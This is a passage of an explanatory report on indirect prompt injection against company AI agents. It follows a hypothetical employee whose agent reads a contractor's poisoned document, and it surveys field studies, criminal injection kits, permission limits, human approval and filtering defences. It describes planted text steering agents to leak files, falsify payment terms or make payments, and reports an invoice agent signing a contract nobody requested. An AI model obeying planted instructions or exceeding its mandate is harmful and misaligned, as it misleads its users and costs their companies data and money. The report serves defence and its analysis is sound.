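In every case except the Word document, the attacker needed a channel for sending data out. An image or link in the agent's answer provided one in all six of these cases, and ReLeak also used created files and the code interpreter. A vendor can close such a channel without making the model better at recognising planted instructions, as Salesforce did when it restricted the addresses its agents could contact. Closing channels would not have helped with the Word document, because the altered figures only had to reach the employee who had asked for the report.

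## What is known of attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have found thousands of planted instructions on public web pages, and criminals are selling tools that put such instructions into emails, PDFs and calendar invitations. None of the reports on these discoveries describes a confirmed loss in which an employee's request retrieved a poisoned company item.

Press coverage often merges four findings that need separate evidence:

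1. Hostile text exists where an agent could read it.
2. An agent read it.
3. The agent obeyed it.
4. Someone suffered a loss as a result.

In Priya's case, the hostile text exists as soon as the contractor saves the document. Her agent reads it when she asks about payment terms, and follows it by telling her the terms are 10 days. The company loses money only if she then pays early, and a colleague who checks the contract could prevent that.

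The expected loss *n* × *p* × *L* depends on *n*, the number of times company agents read a poisoned item. This equals *T* × *a*, where *T* is the number of poisoned items and *a* is the average number of times agents read each one. Web surveys help estimate *T* for public pages, but they don't measure *a*.

### Planted text on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed counts, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Both they and Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* draw on the companies' own monitoring. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns found by another security company,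 Zscaler.

| Source | Period | Sample and detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | October 2025 | 1.2 billion web addresses; search for 3,963 typical phrases, then review of the matches | 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages |
| Google | November 2025 to February 2026 | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages; phrase search, sorting by Gemini, then human review | Malicious instructions up 32%; no counts |
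| Unit 42 | Published March 2026 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | 12 cases described; no total |
| Forcepoint | Published April 2026 | Alerts for typical phrases on live sites | 10 verified instructions |
| Zscaler, in Mascellino | Published July 2026 | Live sites | 2 campaigns |

All five establish that hostile text exists. None of them observed a company's agent reading or obeying it.

Khodayari and colleagues' count comes to about eight pages per million. The true figure is probably higher, because a phrase search misses unfamiliar wording and most text in other languages, and a site can show planted text to AI agents alone. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login. Company drives and mailboxes are all behind logins, so the survey gives no estimate for the places Priya's agent searches.

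Common aims of the instructions across the study were to stop AI systems from using a site's content and to identify automated visitors. Most were not attempts at theft, and the most widespread was a request for random numbers. Site operators had put 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18% were in material other people had supplied, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. The last two groups are closer to the contractor's document, because the person who planted the text did not run the site.

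Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions at that time. AI agents have almost certainly read some of these pages since then, but nobody has published a count.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions, each on its original page, by asking 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, followed them in 5 of 800 runs. Some runs failed only because the page was too long for the model, which partly explains the low rate.

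The rate rose to 3.9% when the models received plain text without the page's formatting. Formatting often reveals that a passage is hidden from human readers, and Khodayari and colleagues think models use this as a clue. An enterprise index that stores only a document's words could remove the same clue. But the models in this test had no tools and could not have sent a file or changed a record, so the study provides little evidence of how much damage an agent might do.

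Google's scan also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few pages tried to steal data, but they looked like experiments, and Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google gave no counts, so the 32% rise could be from 25 malicious instructions to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. AI News (2026) nevertheless reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" enterprise agents. Google had looked only at the pages, so its scan could not show whether any agents obeyed the text.

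Unit 42 found attacks with more obviously criminal aims, including making unauthorised payments and deleting databases. One scam advertisement for "military" glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 calls such attacks "actively weaponized", which fairly describes the scammers' intent. It knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past an ad-checking system in use, and it acknowledges that defenders have limited knowledge of which methods succeed.

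The two campaigns that Zscaler found targeted agents doing ordinary work. In one, a fake software documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence with cryptocurrency. Zscaler ran its own agent against the page in an isolated test with 26 models, and the agent paid when using four of them. No other agent is known to have paid. The other campaign impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two models rated the fake site as legitimate, but no model did so when it also had the genuine site for comparison.

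### Email and tools for sale

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it in future (Microsoft, 2026). The prompts came from 31 real businesses promoting themselves. The links were often behind buttons for summarising a web page, and clicking one opened the user's assistant with the instructions already filled in.

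This attack resembles SearchLeak more than EchoLeak, because the instructions arrive through a click and the assistant does not have to retrieve anything. If the instructions worked, the harm would be to integrity. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of a biased recommendation. It doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instructions. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

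Even this fairly clear count became less accurate when others repeated it. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the organisation's AI incident monitor, puts the number of companies at over 50. This appears to be the number of prompts, not the number of companies that wrote them. Anyone who uses such entries to estimate how often attacks occur will repeat mistakes of this kind, and may count attempts as successes.

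Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain instructions for AI agents. One sample was an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement with a planted request to send spreadsheets to an outside address. An employee might well file such a document without checking it closely.

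Proofpoint, which sells email security, thinks it debatable whether an agent would process the text in that sample as the criminals intended. It had not seen the email technique used regularly or on a large scale. Its researchers suspect that criminals have had little reason to switch because deceiving people still works well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates Proofpoint's report to July 2026. An advertisement for a tool doesn't prove that the tool works or that a buyer has used it successfully.

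### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of the company's AI tools. The loss is not in dispute, but the published account does not describe a poisoned document.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the intruders had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers,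 and began emptying the exchange's wallets.

In the attacks covered so far, an outsider's text misleads an agent working for an honest employee. At Binance, the intruders already controlled an employee's computer. They might have used the AI tool just as that employee could, in which case a filter for planted instructions in retrieved text would have found nothing. The case is therefore evidence about what people can do with an internal AI tool once they have access to it, and not about attacks through retrieved documents.

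It is also unclear how much the AI tool contributed to the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the use of the victim's own AI was the only new element and the other steps did not require a model. If the intruders could have reached the two developers' systems some other way, the theft might have happened without the tool, so it would be a mistake to attribute the full $6.3 billion to it.

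### Why cases may go unrecorded

A company could lose data or money to a poisoned document without anyone finding out why. To confirm such a case, an investigator has to trace the loss to something the agent did, and then to the document that led the agent to do it. If Priya pays an invoice 50 days early, her manager will probably assume that she misread the contract.

By the time a planted memory affects an agent's behaviour, the records an investigator needs may be gone. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia warns in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that an agent may act on a planted memory weeks after saving it. Microsoft's instructions for finding the promotional links let security teams search up to 30 days of raw data. If an employee clicked a link on 1 September and the assistant gave a biased recommendation on 15 October, the click would be 44 days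 old, and investigators could find it only if the company had kept its own copy of the logs.

Vendors' repairs can also make past attacks harder to investigate. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak and ReLeak on its own servers, so customers had less reason to search their records for signs of an earlier attack. Neither flaw has any known victims. Microsoft also says it could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in Copilot, so testing an old poisoned email on today's product won't show an investigator whether it once worked.

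Companies that discover an attack may not disclose it. Breach-notification laws mainly cover personal data, and stock-market rules cover events that matter to investors. A leak of price quotations for packaging might fall under neither, and a company generally has no duty to announce that its agent followed instructions planted in a document.

Segal points out that cases like Binance's may also go unreported because an employee who ran malware during a job interview would have to admit to looking for another job. This matters less for poisoned documents, because Priya has nothing to confess and would fail to report the attack only because she doesn't know anything happened.

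### How much the silence can tell

Because of these gaps, a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The gaps are not evidence that attacks are common, since they would exist even if there had been no attacks.

Suppose there have been *N* losses of this kind, and each independently had a probability *d* of being discovered, confirmed and published. The chance that none became public is

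(1 − *d*)ᴺ

If *d* is 10%, this chance falls below 5% after 29 losses, so continued silence would make a larger number unlikely. Reaching the same threshold takes 299 losses if *d* is 1%, and about 3,000 if *d* is 0.1%. The silence therefore sets a rough upper limit on *N*, but that limit depends on *d*, which nobody has measured. *N* could also be zero whatever the value of *d*.

There is some reason to think successful attacks were still uncommon when these reports came out. Google found little use of advanced methods on the public web, and Proofpoint saw criminals succeeding without them. But neither could look inside most companies' files, where a targeted attack would leave traces. Many of the firms searching for these attacks also sell protection against them, so one that found a clear case would have had a strong reason to publish the first confirmed loss, though the customer might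 have refused permission.

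## How limiting an agent's permissions and reach bounds the damage

A company can limit the damage from an attack without knowing how often attacks happen. The expected loss is *n* × *p* × *L*, where *n* is the number of encounters, *p* is the success rate and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. Nobody has measured *n*, and *p* varies from model to model. But the company chooses which files its agents can open, which records they can edit and where they can send data. Those choices limit *L* by capping the data an attack can steal and the records it can alter, even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads.

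For a given task, let *Read* be the items the agent can open, *Write* the records it can change, and *Send* the people it can get data to by any route. Then, whatever the planted text asks for,

leaked data ⊆ *Read*, and recipients ⊆ *Send*

altered records ⊆ *Write*

According to Rusu (2026), in *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei*, planted text can only misuse permissions the company has already granted, so restricting those permissions limits the damage. David C describes the worst case as whatever could happen if an attacker had direct use of the agent's tools.

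When a company works out these three sets, it has to include what the agent could reach indirectly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the example of finding out whether a user called O'Hara has any way to access a certain file. This means checking whether he may open the file, whether he may change the list of people who can, and whether he may change who controls that list. In the same way, an agent that can edit sharing settings can add people to *Send*. An agent whose output other agents trust can get them to use their rights on its behalf, so those agents' files and tools belong in its sets too.

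The bound doesn't cover false answers. An agent with no tools at all can still tell Priya the wrong payment terms.

### Limits outside the model

If Priya's company gives its agent a credential that opens only the procurement folder, the file server rejects requests for anything else, no matter what the model outputs. Instructing the model to read only that folder does not guarantee the same limit, because the instruction is part of the model's input, alongside the contractor's text, and the model may follow either.

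David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards that don't depend on a language model than into keeping hostile text away from the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, likewise calls instructions alone a weak defence. It advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment system should enforce payment limits, and the network should block unapproved destinations.

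In one of the guide's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Text planted in the company's code instructs the agent to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may try to do both, but the code repository's rules block those changes, and the agent doesn't have permission to add its work to the finished product. The attack wastes some time and produces a bad proposal that someone has to reject.

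OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to decide. If an agent reads customers' cases and drafts replies, but a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one on its own. It has still read the sensitive records, though, and the approval step doesn't block any other way they could leak.

Permissions can also be too crude to express what the company wants. In another of OpenAI's examples, which involves no attacker, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can keep moving. Each system allows the payment because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The bound still holds, but *Write*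 contains more than the company realised when it approved the vendor and the amount.

### Priya's agent with narrower limits

Suppose Priya's account can open 40,000 files and her agent has all her rights. The company could restrict the agent to a procurement folder of 300 files, close every outbound channel, or do both. Suppose a colleague has filed a copy of the contractor's document in that folder, where notes about suppliers belong, so the agent can retrieve it under any of these limits.

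| Limits on the agent | Most files that could reach an outsider | Could it still give Priya a false payment term? |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's full rights, with an open outbound channel | 40,000 | Yes |
| Procurement folder only, with an open outbound channel | 300 | Yes |
| All outbound channels closed | 0 | Yes |

The folder limit reduces the number of exposed files by more than 99%, but the number of files is only a rough guide to the possible loss. This contractor wants the rival suppliers' quotations, which a company would probably keep in the procurement folder, so the limit may not protect them at all. To protect them, the company would have to restrict the agent further, perhaps to the packaging supplier's own subfolder.

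These numbers are upper limits rather than forecasts, because an agent answering one question reads only a small part of what it could open. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot, for example, could take only what was already in the model's input. But a company that plans for the upper limit doesn't have to predict which files the agent will read.

The zero in the last row is correct only if the list of channels is complete. The contractor can read the shared project folder, so if the agent can save files there, that folder is an outbound channel. Some agents in the APEX-Harm tests leaked information this way, and the risk is easy to overlook because saving a file looks like internal work. Priya could also paste the agent's answer into an email to the contractor, which no limit on the agent would prevent.

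If the agent can also edit payment records, the contractor's text could get it to change the terms from 60 days to 10 without Priya typing anything. Paying a $100,000 invoice 50 days early would still cost the company about $700. If the same record holds the supplier's bank details, the text could get the agent to change those too, and the company could lose the whole $100,000.

The company could remove the agent's right to edit, which would empty *Write*, or keep the right and require a second person to approve each change. Saltzer and Schroeder call the second option separation of privilege and compare it to a bank safe-deposit box that needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. Similarly, an attacker who deceived the agent could change the record only if a colleague also approved the change.

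Priya's own confirmation would be a much weaker check. The agent has just told her the terms are 10 days, so a request to update the record to 10 days would look right to her. Her colleague adds protection only if he checks the signed contract. If he asks the agent for the terms instead, the poisoned document could mislead him too.

### Least privilege

The oldest argument for narrow limits is the principle of least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles for designing secure systems. It holds that every program and every user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military rule of need-to-know, and they presented all eight principles as warnings of possible trouble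 rather than absolute rules.

An agent that inherits all of Priya's rights has far more access than it needs, since it can open 40,000 files but needs only one contract to answer her question. Limiting access to what is needed is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent's job changes with each request. Answering a question about payment terms takes one contract, while explaining why packaging costs have risen might require invoices, quotations and two years of email.

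OpenAI's approach is to set an agent's rights for each task. When Priya makes a request, the software creates a token that records who asked, which agent is working and what it may do. The software then exchanges the token for narrower credentials, each for a particular system and action. If the task requires more access than the original permission allows, the agent has to stop and ask for it. The company should set the initial scope from Priya's request before the agent retrieves anything. If the model could widen its own access after reading the contractor's text, that text could influence the limit. Two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, apply related ideas by tracking how untrusted data can affect an agent's actions.

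Narrow permissions can make an agent's answers worse. If the supplier agreed to new terms in an email outside the procurement folder, the agent will report the old ones, and Priya won't know that anything is missing. Such limits usually fail because employees complain about incomplete answers, an administrator widens the agent's access, and nobody narrows it again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say that companies often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. Their examples are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

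**Read-only access** goes further by preventing the agent from changing any records, but it doesn't prevent leaks or false answers. Rusu points out that a misled agent could omit unfavourable clauses from a contract analysis that still looks complete and follows the requested format. Priya also loses much of the benefit of automation because she has to enter the payment terms herself, and if the agent has given her a false figure, she may enter it.

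OpenAI warns that an update can give a read-only tool the ability to write, and recommends blocking new actions until whoever is responsible for the tool has reviewed them. Even a tool that only reads web pages can send data out, because fetching a page means sending a request to an outside server, and that request can contain the data.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent's access lasts. Someone who steals a credential that works for 15 minutes can't use it the next day, while the password to a shared account may work for years. Expiry does little to stop planted text during the task, when the credential is still valid. Long jobs can also fail halfway through if nobody renews the agent's access.

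Short-lived credentials typically fail when access lasts longer than the company thinks. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may not cancel a token the agent has already passed to another service, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A security team therefore has to stop the task and cancel the credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a customer-support agent that checks its permissions when it starts and then keeps relying on the result, so it can still use sensitive account functions after an attacker takes over a scheduling component. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should check every access to every object, and they were sceptical of designs that saved time by remembering an earlier decision.

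### The lethal trifecta

Least privilege tells a company to remove rights that a task doesn't need. It gives no guidance on which of the remaining rights are dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three that allow data theft when one agent has all of them:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

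Priya's agent has all three if it can read the quotations, retrieve the contractor's document and send email. If it lacks any one of them, the contractor can't use it to steal the quotations.

Willison argues that limiting an agent's permissions and reach is the only reliable protection, because models follow instructions in the content they read and nobody knows how to prevent this every time. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Vendors have promptly fixed most of the demonstrated attacks he has collected, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. But they can't do this for customers who assemble their own agents with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models, because one supplier's tool may read private files, another's may contact outside websites, and neither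 supplier controls the combination.

Of the three capabilities, outside communication is usually the easiest to give up. An agent needs private data to answer Priya's question, and it needs to read content from outsiders to process invoices or supplier emails. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests ChatGPT can send to outside servers. On his blog, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomes it because the limits don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also mislead. According to OpenAI's help page, planted text can still get into the model's input and make its answers less accurate. The mode would therefore protect the quotations but not the payment terms.

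Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says the mode is for people at higher risk and makes the product less useful in some ways. In Priya's company, **closing outbound channels** would stop the agent from emailing a supplier or looking up the supplier's website, but it could still draft a message for Priya to send. This defence usually fails because of a channel that nobody closed properly, as in EchoLeak and ReLeak.

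In September 2025, *The Economist* argued that AI engineers should learn from the Victorians, who made their structures stronger than necessary because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. By this reasoning, enough overlapping protections could make an unreliable model acceptable. Willison agreed with most of the argument but thought it wrong for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% of cases that get through.

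EchoLeak supports Willison's argument, since patient researchers got past four safeguards in the same product. But his argument applies most strongly to attackers who can keep trying and see the results. Priya's contractor may have only one document in the right folder and no way to see how the agent responded. Extra protections would lower the contractor's chance of success, and removing one of the three abilities would protect the quotations if those protections failed. A company has no reason to choose between these measures unless paying for one makes the other harder to afford.

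The trifecta covers only data theft, a clearer weakness that Willison acknowledges. An agent without an outside channel would pass his test but could still falsify reports, as Copilot did with the self-copying Word document.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover changes as well as leaks. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

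- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes things or communicates externally

A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty input. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker tries to trick with a spam message in order to steal the user's mail. If the assistant processes only mail from trusted senders, it never reads the spam. Another option is to run it in a test environment that contains no real mail. A third is to let it write only to trusted recipients, or to have a person check each draft before it is sent. Any of these restrictions stops the theft, but each leaves the user with a very different product.

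In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison was at first enthusiastic about the rule, mainly because it covered agents that change things. He then objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", including A with C. An agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) might do harm even without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram. His reply fixes the logic, but the rule now depends heavily on what a company considers sensitive. Priya's colleagues might not consider a page of notes about suppliers a sensitive system, even though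 it becomes one if another agent uses those notes to schedule payments.

An agent limited to A and B can still mislead its user. Priya's agent could read the contractor's document and the signed contract, send nothing, change nothing and still wrongly tell her 10 days. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence results that the rule doesn't prevent, but the consequences may be higher for a company that bases decisions on those responses.

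Because the rule applies to each session, a company can satisfy it by using separate agents for outside and internal content. One would read supplier emails and the contractor's documents but have no access to quotations or payment records. The other would work with checked contracts and payment records and never read anything from outside. Meta also describes a one-way switch within a single session, where an agent first searches the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

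The separation makes some ordinary work awkward. To compare the supplier's latest invoice with the signed contract, Priya needs information from both sides. If the outside agent writes a summary for the internal one, the summary may include the planted instructions. If it can pass on only a number of days, it can't pass on instructions, but it can still pass on a false figure of 10. The typical failure is therefore relying too much on what one agent passes to another. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept its actions without checking them.

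It is also hard to track which text came from outside. For an internal coding agent, Meta suggests filtering data by its author. That would exclude the contractor's original document, but not the copy that Priya's colleague filed if the system lists the colleague as the author. A report that Copilot wrote from a self-copying Word document would probably list an employee as its author too. To keep outside text separate, the system would have to apply the "outside" label to every file made from it.

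David C credits Willison and Baibhav Bista with a rule under which an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the content it reads. The rule is stricter than Meta's, and its author accepted that it would "massively limit" use, according to The Record, a cyber security news site.

### How well people check what agents do

When an agent needs broad rights to do its job, companies limit it by requiring **confirmation of consequential actions**. Meta requires supervision when an agent has all three properties. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners calls for human approval of high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. How well this protects a company depends on how often people notice a bad request.

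*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, a research company replaced one of these requests with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

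The testers were working in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was explaining why it had made an automated alternative the default. Still, the experiment measured refusals directly, and they fell over the course of a session, as one would expect if approval becomes a habit.

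In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because most of the requests are probably harmless. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People evidently read and refuse some things, although many of the rejected plans may have been unhelpful rather than dangerous.

The figures matter a great deal for the value of approval. Earlier, 50 encounters at a 2.4% success rate produced an average of 1.2 successful attacks. If every harmful action needs approval and the person checking catches a share *c* of them, the average falls to

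1.2 × (1 − *c*)

At the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6%, this figure is 1.04. At the 5% rate after many requests, it is 1.14, so the approval step makes almost no difference. If Priya's colleague compares every proposed change with the signed contract and catches 90% of the false ones, it is 0.12. The testers were judging technical commands, and finance staff may not do as badly with payment changes. A change from 60 days to 10 is easier to understand than a line of code, and staff can check it against the contract.

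Companies can make approval more effective by asking for it less often and giving reviewers more information. Routine lookups would need no approval. OpenAI recommends that reviewers see the proposed effect, the record that would change and where any data would go. Priya's colleague could see "payment terms: 60 days to 10 days", with a link to the document the agent relied on.

Approval also takes time. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under the automated system than it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The system uses a classifier to review each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection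 attempts succeeded against the company's newest models with the classifier on. The evaluators had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against attacks adapted to the new system.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real work. It examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of automated ones. Users chose their mode and may have used the two for different tasks, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

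Willison accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He favours looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Companies can plan more safely around this approach, because a classifier lowers the chance of a harmful action, while an agent without permission to edit payment records can't edit them even if every other check fails. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

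### How much access agents have in practice

Users often remove the limits on their agents. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, while another 43% have rules so broad that they have nearly the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

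These people are mostly writing software. Their settings show how people respond when a limit keeps interrupting them, but not how many company files an agent in a finance department can open. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards less governed tools. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, a protection has to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly.

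Vendors also give agents broad permissions by default. Nearly all of the 100 agents in Adversa AI's review had essentially all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and many companies will have all three from the first day unless they change the default settings.

A company can assess its own exposure without an industry average by listing what each agent's credentials let it open, which records it can change, and which outside addresses or shared folders it can write to. OpenAI suggests keeping an inventory that also names an owner and a business purpose for every agent. For Priya's agent, the list would include the 40,000 files, and someone could then ask why a tool for looking up supplier terms needs access to more than the procurement folder.

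The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advises them, in its summary of the guidance, to introduce agents in stages and monitor them continuously. Advice in New Business is to give agents the minimum access for the shortest time, and to decide before connecting one to real systems who can stop it.

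OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Its list also includes "excessive agency". OpenAI pairs this risk with the misuse of tools. It recommends testing capabilities together, because those a company has approved separately can combine into an effect nobody intended. For example, a tool that reads quotations and a tool that sends email may each pass a review, but an agent with both can send the quotations to the contractor.

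The guidance differs on how much agents should eventually be able to do. The government agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work. Taken literally, this would rule out Priya's agent, since supplier contracts and quotations are confidential. OpenAI, which sells agents, suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and widening access as evidence builds that the limits work. Under that approach, Priya's company might begin with a read-only agent for signed contracts and add supplier emails later. Each time it widens access, it should reassess what the agent can read, change and send, because a new source of outside text can make an existing permission dangerous.

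## Tests of defences that filter retrieved text or restrict its effects

Even with narrow permissions, Priya's agent may read the contractor's document while it is able to do something consequential, such as update payment records. Some defences make the model less likely to obey planted text, while others restrict what the agent can do if the model obeys. Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic if the system's design guarantees that a particular attack will fail even though the model is unpredictable. In July 2025, Microsoft described using both kinds to protect its own products.

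### Marking, classifiers and training

Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks outside text before it enters the model's input. It puts a random delimiter at each end, inserts a special character throughout, or converts the whole text to a standard encoding. The model's standing instructions prohibit following commands in marked text, but the model can still follow them.

Microsoft also uses a classifier, Prompt Shields, which it trained on known attacks in several languages. When the classifier flags a passage, the application has to block it or respond in some other way. Its alerts also go to a console where a company's security staff can compare them with other signs of an attack.

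Classifiers also flag harmless text. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of how defences against planted memories impair ordinary use, cites an early result from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. With no attack under way, a detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. GPT-4o is an old model and newer classifiers may do better, but a finance manual consists largely of instructions, and a classifier still has to tell those apart from the contractor's.

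Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in data. One such model, Meta SecAlign, followed 1.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo but 9.0% of those in *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with stronger attacks and tasks that require the agent to adapt as it works. Most of the defences added to GPT-4o let very few attacks through in *AgentDyn*, but only because they also blocked so much ordinary work.

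Attackers have defeated many filters by adapting to them, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested defences in pairs. Attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on average when both defences worked on the text, and 1.7% when one worked on the text and the other restricted the agent's tools or checked its actions. The average was lower for the mixed pairs because the second defence could still block a harmful action after the first had missed the planted text. With either kind of pair, agents completed fewer ordinary tasks than they did with the better of the two defences alone.

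A stack of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5.0% of ordinary tasks. With one lightweight pair of defences, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks. A company therefore needs both figures to judge a defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that models interpret and plan while separate software enforces the limits.

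### Microsoft's other layers

Microsoft doesn't expect to block every injection, so it uses other layers to limit the effects of those that get through. Administrators can keep Copilot from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route and looked for similar ones. Where a risk remained, it relied on the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook could draft an email, but the user had to approve the text and send it.

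By June 2026 Copilot could send email, create documents and update calendar entries, according to Microsoft (2026), so a planted instruction could be used to attempt more actions than in the Outlook example. The ReLeak attacks that summer showed the limits of blocking routes one at a time. Microsoft had promised in 2025 deterministic blocking of "known" methods of taking data out, but Cato's researchers found three that were still open.

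In July 2026 Microsoft began previewing a filter in Defender for Office 365, its email security service, that treats messages containing prompt injections as phishing and quarantines them before Copilot reads them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that the feature is on by default for customers with the higher-priced Plan 2, and that general release is due in early September. The filter reduces the number of poisoned items that agents encounter, but it would not stop the contractor's document, which arrived through a shared folder.

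### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and uses tools and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL does not try to recognise hostile text. Willison (2025) explains what CaMeL adds to the earlier design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

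Suppose Priya asks her agent to find the packaging supplier's payment terms, enter them in the payment record, and email a confirmation to the contact named in the supplier's file. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

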